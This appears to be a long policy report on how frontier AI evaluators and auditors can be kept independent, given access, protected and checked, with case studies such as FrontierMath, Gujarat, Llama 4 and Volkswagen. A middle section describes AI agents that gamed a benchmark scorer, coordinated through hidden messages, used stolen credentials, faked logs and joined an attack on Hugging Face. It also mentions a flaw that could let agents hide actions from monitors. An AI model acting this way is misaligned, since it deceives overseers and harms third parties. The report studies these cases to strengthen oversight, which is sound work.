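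Before granting California's voluntary credential for auditors, the Government Operations Agency must consider whether an auditor is free from the audited company's control in reaching conclusions and has no "operational or management dependence" on it, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An earlier draft also ruled out financial dependence. The final law instead tells the agency to consider whether the auditor manages conflicts well enough to keep financial relationships from affecting its judgement, and it lets the auditor accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates. An auditor with only one client might therefore still qualify, though the state could discover this dependence later from the auditor's yearly report.

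The rules in both states apply to audits, so they often won't cover a group that a developer hires only to run a cyber range and report the score, even if the developer cites that score as independent evidence. Europe's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to covering this case because it asks that the people who test the model be independent. A signatory that can find only a closely tied evaluator should use the Code's exemption and say so, rather than call that evaluator independent, so that readers know nobody outside the company tested the model.

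### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The FrontierMath benchmark is a well-known example of an initially undisclosed tie between an evaluator and a developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, released the benchmark of original, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch revealed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known about OpenAI's support.

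In January 2025, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied to criticism on the online forum LessWrong. He accepted that Epoch had been wrong not to be more open. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Only a verbal agreement stopped OpenAI from using them in training.

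Epoch then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, but Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 so that it could check models independently. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This suggests that Epoch was still willing to publish a result unfavorable to its funder. It does not prove that OpenAI's figure was false, because the two tests used different model versions, computing budgets and sets of problems.

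Readers in December could not judge OpenAI's FrontierMath score properly because they did not know that the company had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. Many research groups take money from AI companies, and the funding alone would not have made the test useless. Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but doubt arose because outsiders could not rule it out.

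The conflict-of-interest rules in Illinois and California would not have helped, because writing a benchmark is not an audit. Anyone relying on a benchmark should ask its makers to state in writing who funded it, who owns the questions, who can see the answers, and whether any contract limits what they may disclose. A clause that forbids an evaluator from naming its funder should count as a failure of independence, however small the payment.

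### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from pollution control in India. The regulator in the state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit yearly pollution audits by private auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

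3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, describes the design. The sample was 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool of money.
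- Independent agencies made random back-checks, in which they repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues found that the old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For particulate matter (dust and soot), they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when about 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants then cut their pollution by about 28% compared with the control group, and the worst polluters cut the most.

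Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the researchers had assigned and paid them than where the plant had. Because the same auditors changed their reporting with their incentives, a licensing authority could not have eliminated the false reports just by removing a few dishonest firms.

The experiment is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, and it deserves more weight in AI policy than it has received. But it changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at the same time, and only the bonus was added later. Nobody can tell how much each of the first three changes contributed, so a government that introduced random assignment alone could not expect to cut false reports by 80%.

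AI evaluation also differs from pollution auditing. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the two readings. Two competent AI evaluators can get different scores for the same model because they use different tools or budgets, without either score being false. Random assignment is also harder because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors who could do the same job. The plants also had reason to fear the regulator, which could punish serious violations. An honest AI audit will have much less effect if the authorities cannot act on it.

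AI evaluations are in one respect easier to check than smoke emissions, which can't be measured again later. A developer can store the tested checkpoint and let someone else repeat the test under the same conditions. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model failed all 10 attempts at a cyber range, and a back-checker records four successes out of 10. If the true success rate were 40%, 10 failures out of 10 would happen only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). Bad luck would be a poor explanation, so the back-checker should look for differences in the model or the harness.

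### Who should pay

Developers pay for most outside evaluations they commission. This needs no new institution, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost, but it also pressures evaluators to keep their client happy. Requiring developers to appoint an auditor for a fixed term, such as three years, and then change to another would reduce this pressure, because the auditor would have no renewal to protect. The auditor could still hope for consulting work later, so the contract should rule that out too.

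A levy on all large developers would mean that no developer pays its evaluator directly. For example, five companies might each pay $4 million a year into a fund, and a public body would use the $20 million to hire evaluators and assign them. The public body needs to make the assignments because if each developer still chose its evaluator and the fund only paid the invoice, the evaluator would have almost as much reason to please the developer as before. Companies would also lobby to keep the levy small, so lawmakers should first decide how much testing to require, then set the levy to cover it.

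Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate results, because they pay when something goes wrong. In the nineteenth century, Hartford Steam Boiler combined insurance with inspections of boilers, whose owners, like AI developers, had an incentive to believe their products were safe. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $200 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to investigate what makes the larger one more likely. Some insurers would also prefer not to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

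The state can pay evaluators out of taxes so that they don't depend on the developer for money, but this doesn't remove political pressure. A government may want its own country's companies to win, or may be a large customer for the model being tested. The government should therefore have to publish its results on the same terms as a private evaluator, except for details that would help attackers.

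For compulsory audits, a levy combined with assigned evaluators seems the best choice. It comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat and doesn't depend on yearly government budgets. The experts who advised California in November 2026 also wanted the state to consider assigning auditors. Until a legislature sets up such a system, it is tolerable for the developer to pay the evaluator if the fee is fixed in advance and the evaluator discloses how much of its income comes from that developer. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

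### Who checks the auditors

The usual first safeguard is accreditation, in which a recognised body certifies an auditor's competence. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. This would suit frontier AI, since a team excellent at testing cyber capability may know nothing about biology. But accrediting bodies mostly examine auditors before they do the work, and the Gujarat auditors filed false reports even though the authorities had approved them.

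Repeat checks examine the work itself, and they can deter false reports even if they cover only a sample. If an overseer rechecks a random fifth of all evaluations, an evaluator that distorts three has a 49% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). Evaluators must not know in advance which evaluations will be rechecked. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired former staff of its American overseer and obtained confidential lists of the audits the overseer planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

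That overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more in 2000 from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board. It sets standards, inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing these companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its rules. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy.

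Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could revoke accreditation and update its methods as fast as the industry changes. The government would have the final say over its standards. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or insure them, so they have a professional interest in a larger market for audits. But they also propose oversight of that market, which a purely self-interested group would not ask for.

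The PCAOB is a good model for inspection, but it does not solve the problem of payment, because listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Even under its supervision, many audits are poor. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in roughly 46% of the audits they reviewed, though the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors choose many audits where they expect problems. Unlike the PCAOB, an overseer of AI audits could inspect every compulsory audit instead of a sample if it could hire enough specialists, because so few companies qualify as large frontier developers.

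California has parts of such a system. AB 1405 requires a public channel for reporting misconduct by registered auditors and protects auditors' employees who report violations. The state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The state passes complaints about licensed accountants to the California Board of Accountancy. Under SB 813, the agency's procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's credential must account for conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations and security lapses. Most of these measures depend on someone noticing a problem and complaining. Neither law requires the state to repeat an auditor's tests, so a careful but dishonest auditor could go undetected for years.

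### Would strict rules leave too few evaluators?

Critics of strict independence rules point out that the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them. If the law excludes everyone with a recent tie, a developer may have nobody competent left to hire, and an independent evaluator who misses a dangerous capability does more harm than a slightly conflicted one who finds it. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection, calling AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging the quality of auditors.

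Regulation also costs money that small evaluators may not have. An analysis for the California Legislature of an earlier version of AB 1405 estimated that running the scheme would cost the state $5–10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would owe $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay this, but a university group might give up auditing. The state could avoid the problem by charging according to income or paying part of the cost itself.

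AB 1405's conflict rules exclude fewer people than the objection suggests, though the shortage is real. The 12-month limit applies to individuals, so an auditing firm can hire a developer's former safety researcher and assign that person to a different client. The limit also doesn't cover former employees whose jobs had nothing to do with the subject of the audit. The ban on reviewing one's own work excludes an evaluator only if it built or ran part of what it would assess. Evaluators can also work together through subcontracting or consortia, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, so an independent firm could lead an audit and bring in a biology team for one part.

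Strict rules might increase the supply of qualified people over time, because evaluators will hire and train staff if they expect steady work. A levy would give them more certainty than one-off contracts. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for researchers and auditors who test systems in good faith and follow established good practice, which would remove one reason to stay out of the field. There is no good evidence yet on how quickly these measures would produce more qualified people.

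In the meantime, lawmakers should keep the bans on shares, result-dependent pay and self-review, since a competent team can usually avoid all three. They could allow temporary waivers for other ties. A developer that wanted a waiver would have to publish the tie, name the alternative evaluators it had approached and explain why none was suitable. It would also have to let a second evaluator without the same tie repeat the most important tests.

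## Settle access, publication and protection from pressure

An evaluator with no ties to the developer can still produce a misleading report if the developer shows it only favorable records or stops it from publishing some of its findings. Both sides should agree on access and publication terms before work starts. Once the work is under way, the evaluator has little to bargain with, because it has already spent its time and needs the developer's goodwill to get more files. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules to correct it.

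### Terms to put in the contract

| Term | What the evaluator should get |
|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | The exact versions under study, including one without safeguards, and permission to query them directly |
| Training data | Samples that the evaluator chooses, and records of how the developer used the data |
| Logs | Complete records for a stated period, or the exact search that the developer used to select them |
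| Code | The code behind the tests, the monitoring and the safeguards |
| Staff | Private interviews with people whom the evaluator picks |
| Time | Enough days to read the material, and a right to return |
| Computing power | A budget and a speed limit that suit the volume of data |
| Scope | A right to follow a finding beyond the original questions |
| Publication | A right to publish conclusions, with a short, closed list of grounds for redaction |

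Evaluators often get much less. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), a guide to setting up the harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire. That is reasonable access for measuring what a model can do, but the list includes no training data, internal code or interviews, so METR could not have used it to check how OpenAI trained the model or decided to release it.

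The AI Evaluator Forum proposes giving embedded evaluators access to the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. If the developer refuses a request, the evaluator can ask whether the company's own risk team can see the material. The forum has also published standard terms, AEF-1, which some evaluators already use.

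Developers have secrets worth protecting. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions their worry that evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise or analyse the material for the auditor, although the auditor would have to trust it.

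### What each assurance level can establish

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much a conclusion depends on trusting the company:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about one system. For example, it could conclude that a model failed a cyber range, provided the company supplied the checkpoint it claimed to supply.
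- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. The auditor could conclude that internal records and interviews support the company's claim to have reviewed the test before release.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes. An auditor might, for instance, check the company's records against evidence that the company did not prepare.
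- AAL-4 lets the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They also want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research and trials that would make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible, because neither is yet technically or organisationally feasible.

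AAL-4 is especially hard because the auditor has to establish that nothing is missing. An auditor who receives everything in one folder cannot tell from its contents whether a second folder exists. No evaluator today can honestly certify that a developer concealed nothing, and whoever commissions an evaluation should not accept a report that claims this.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed public example of outside access concerns an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (models that work through tasks by themselves) on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Roughly 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents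 sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to investigate the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had just called for investigations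 into how training and deployment produce the motives behind such incidents. The investigators could therefore answer only some of the questions METR considered important.

OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how an attack worked but not how many agents behaved differently. The investigators reported gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In total, they spent six days on site, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

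The investigators also tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This is a good check for other evaluators to copy, because a developer that removed awkward transcripts would leave messages with no matching transcript. It can't rule out deception, since OpenAI supplied both sets of records and the investigators could not search its systems.

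Most of the transcripts were very long, so computing speed mattered. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading them all once would take at least 163 minutes at the original limit (6.5 billion ÷ 40 million) and 16 minutes at the final one. During a two-day visit, the higher limit could give an evaluator time to notice a mistake and rerun the analysis.

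No human could read so much in six days, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis containing errors, some of which the investigators did not notice at first. In one case, an analysis agent described how another agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation itself, because it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. Evaluators in this position should have the right to run another company's model on the premises and compare the two analyses, at least for a sample.

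The logs were not fully reliable either. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, apparently small experiments by agents trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way but couldn't rule this out. Developers should continuously copy logs to somewhere the tested model cannot reach.

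The report deserves considerable trust on the seven questions, partly because it is open about these weaknesses. But it would have been much weaker if OpenAI had kept to the original two days, and the investigators had no right to insist on more. It also doesn't confirm OpenAI's own account, which OpenAI released the same day as a separate 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen that report before publication and did not check its claims.

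### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The following month METR proposed a method for alignment assessments, which examine whether a developer's models pursue goals the developer did not intend. Mother Jones reports that METR's ideal was for evaluators who run their own experiments to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

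OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November, and Anthropic had announced its arrangement with METR a month earlier. They differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; free contact only with approved employees |
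| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR's proposal |
| Transluce, a research nonprofit, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
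| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No customer data or legally privileged messages, and usually no model architecture |

Apollo's assessment has the clearest design. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not attempt it under strong tests, that they have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing definite claims because evaluators can verify or falsify them. One confirmed attempt in the logs would disprove the third claim, but almost no evidence could disprove a general statement that OpenAI "takes subversion seriously".

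METR can set its own priorities and choose experiments, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement about scope. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking this is the main purpose of the audit that Illinois will require from 2028, so the projects would not satisfy that law even if all four succeeded.

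Critics also object to OpenAI's control over who takes part in evaluations. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, the company in many cases approves each member of the evaluation team and chooses which employees they may speak to. Boise State Public Radio reported Sydney Von Arx's criticism of the interview rules. She also said that no evaluators can read Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

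OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the evaluators helped shape them. Security is a good reason to check evaluators' backgrounds and make them use company computers, but a weaker reason to choose whom they interview, because the employees already know the secrets and the evaluators are bound to confidentiality. Slack is a harder case because it also contains private and legal conversations. One compromise would be to let evaluators search the channels about safety and testing, using search terms they choose.

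Anthropic's terms look much better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises METR's team employee-like access and says METR will publish its risk assessments. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. It withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it. The team must also keep its work confidential from METR colleagues who work on other Anthropic projects. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic, under a separate three-level system.

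Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can decline to renew the invitation. The arrangement will be shown to work only when METR publishes something that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

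### Corrections, redactions and editorial control

Every developer will want to read the report before publication, and it is reasonable to allow this. But the contract needs to specify what the developer may change. Suppose an evaluator's draft states that a monitor missed 40 of 200 planted attacks because it cannot read compressed files. The developer might reply in three ways:

- It shows from the logs that the monitor missed 30 attacks. This is a factual correction, and the evaluator should check the logs and change the number.
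- It asks the evaluator to leave out the detail about compressed files until it has fixed the problem. This is a security redaction, which is legitimate if it is temporary and the report mentions it.
- It asks the evaluator to write that the monitor "caught 85% of attacks" and to move the failures to an appendix. This is editorial control, and the evaluator should be free to refuse.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is the riskiest of these grounds because a developer could claim that it covers almost anything the company holds. The contract should therefore bar redaction of the evaluator's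 conclusions, even where some of the evidence has to stay secret. An opinion article in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should settle disputes, and that the published record should include the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement.

Publication terms vary widely in practice. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's whole post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters reports that the two organisations gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and that they could not reveal where OpenAI had redacted it. They said they expected more transparency in future.

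For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They reported that it had not. Every evaluation contract should provide for such a statement, because it takes almost no effort and lets readers know if something important is missing without revealing what it is. Anthropic goes further. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly call those redactions excessive.

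Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but OpenAI can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an employee mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is a sensible protection against rumours, but asking for confirmation may reveal which employee talked.

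Redaction rules do not prevent evaluators from softening their own reports. Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that wanting to keep good relationships and not discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. Few evaluators disclose this much, but keeping the first draft sent to the developer, along with the developer's comments, would let an overseer judge later how much had changed.

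### Keep a log of requests, refusals, delays and edits

The evaluator should record each request on the day it makes it, who received it, when the answer came and what reason the developer gave for any refusal. It should do the same for every proposed change to the report. The Hugging Face investigation shows what such a log might contain:

| Subject | OpenAI's response | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
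| More complete transcripts | Supplied a broader set on the third visit | Coverage rose to a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the board |
| The main model in the attack | Unavailable; OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted it | The investigators could not run experiments on it |
| Exact times of agents' actions | OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them all in time, but retrieved 20 | The investigators estimated the rest and used the 20 as a check |
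| Over 100 excerpts of the models' reasoning | Limited to 30 for reasons of intellectual property | The investigators paraphrased some of the others |

None of these responses is suspicious by itself, but a log can reveal a pattern. Suppose a developer usually answers requests in two days, but takes 15 days to answer each of the six that concern a failed safeguard. In a six-week engagement, the evaluator would spend about a third of its time waiting for the most important evidence. The delay might be innocent, since files about failures often need a lawyer's review, but the developer should have to explain it. Without recorded dates, the evaluator would have only an impression that the developer had been slow.

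The evaluator should keep a copy of the log outside the developer's systems and publish at least the number of requests, refusals and late answers. It also needs someone to complain to while there is still time to act. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to allow prompt and unfiltered communication with their boards, so under the contract, any refusal lasting more than five working days could go to a named board member.

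### Protect the people who talk to evaluators

A log does not show which conversations employees avoided out of fear. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC (2026) reported. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors. According to TheZvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

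Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the employees shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, if someone broke a rule on handling information while telling an evaluator something useful. But the dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Developers could reduce this fear by giving every employee a written list of what they may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

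OpenAI already had a policy for employees who raise concerns, which it published in January (OpenAI, 2026). The policy protects employees who report concerns about AI safety, the law or company policies. AIWI, a group that campaigns for companies to publish such policies, called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). If Balesni's account of his colleagues is accurate, they still did not feel safe nine months later, even with a comparatively good policy.

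In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew notes that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also protect whistleblowers. SB 53 covers employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. That list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who reports a danger only to METR may lack the protection they would have if they reported it to the Attorney General. Lawmakers who require audits should add the auditor to the list.

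Evaluators who work without a contract risk being sued or losing their accounts, because tests such as trying to make a public model produce attack instructions may break the developer's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined the policies, access rules and enforcement of seven major companies and proposed alternatives that would let more people test their systems. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for legal and technical "safe harbors". A legal one is a developer's promise not to sue over good-faith testing, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend the researcher's account for it.

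Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but want them drafted so that injured people still have a remedy. A developer's promise cannot waive the rights of another company whose systems a test damages, or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges under computer crime laws, which only legislators can change. An evaluator should therefore get written permission from both the developer and the owner of every system that a test might reach.

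### Require an answer to each finding

Access and publication achieve little if the developer ignores the result. The Belfer Center study of 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 found no specific and proportionate public response to 86% of significant findings. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings that its researchers could trace to a particular model or developer, and only one case led to binding action.

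The study could not count quiet repairs, so companies probably fix more than the remaining 14%, but outsiders can't tell how much more. OpenAI, for example, told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the repairs. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

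A contract can close this gap by requiring the developer to answer each finding in writing within, say, 30 days. The developer would either accept the finding and give a date for the repair, or reject it with reasons. The evaluator would then repeat the original test on the repaired system and publish whether the problem remained. The evaluator would need continued access after the main report, so the contract should reserve a few days of work and enough computing power for the retest.

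## Check that the model tested is the model in use

For model years 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

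Outsiders exposed this by measuring cars' emissions on the road. According to JD Supra, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, noticed discrepancies in European test data and commissioned a study from West Virginia University. The researchers drove cars fitted with measuring instruments on ordinary roads and found that two Volkswagen models emitted far more than they should have. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published by California's air regulator, CARB, credits that work with raising the questions that led officials to the software. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests designed to look for such "defeat devices" (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015).

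Checking that the model tested is the model in use can't catch a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. Volkswagen's laboratory cars ran the same software as its showroom cars, so a check that they matched would have found nothing wrong. AI evaluators can copy the idea of measuring a product as its customers use it, but models differ from cars in ways that matter here. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure it again years later, whereas most people reach frontier models through the developer's servers, where the developer can replace the model for everybody overnight. Emissions also have a legal limit in grams per mile, but model behaviour has no equivalent, and a model's answers vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

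### How the two can differ

A model's core is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The public product also includes system instructions (text the developer adds before the user's message), filters, and the software that runs the whole system. A change to any of these can make an evaluation misleading.

| Difference | Example | Are the weights different? |
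|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | The evaluator tests a version from March, but the developer releases one from May | Yes |
| Special variant | The developer tunes a copy to do well in a ranking | Yes |
| Compressed copy | The company running the model stores each weight less precisely to save money, which is called quantisation | Yes |
| System instructions | The test account has instructions to refuse more requests | No |
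| Safeguards | The filters are off in the test but on in public | No, if the filters are separate from the model |
| Silent update | The developer replaces the model but keeps its name | Usually |

Some of these differences arise by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. In the same year, rogue employees or bad updates changed the system instructions of xAI's Grok on the social network X in three separate incidents. Inspecting only Grok's weights would not have revealed any of these changes.

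### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. A Maverick model also appeared on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this model ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the model on LMArena was not the one Meta had released. It was labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta had tuned it for conversation. Users noticed that the released model did not write the same expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with their prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting. LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked below several older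 rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

Meta replied that it experimented with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that the label correctly included the word "experimental". However, readers had no notice that the score did not apply to the model they could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also apologised for the confusion and changed its submission rules.

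Meta's label was accurate but insufficient, because people who read a ranking expect to get the model that earned the score. The difference came to light only because it was easy to see. If a developer gave a safety evaluator a variant tuned to refuse more requests for help with weapons, the variant might look exactly like the released model in ordinary conversation. Evaluators therefore need checks that don't depend on users noticing a change in style.

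### Compare the files

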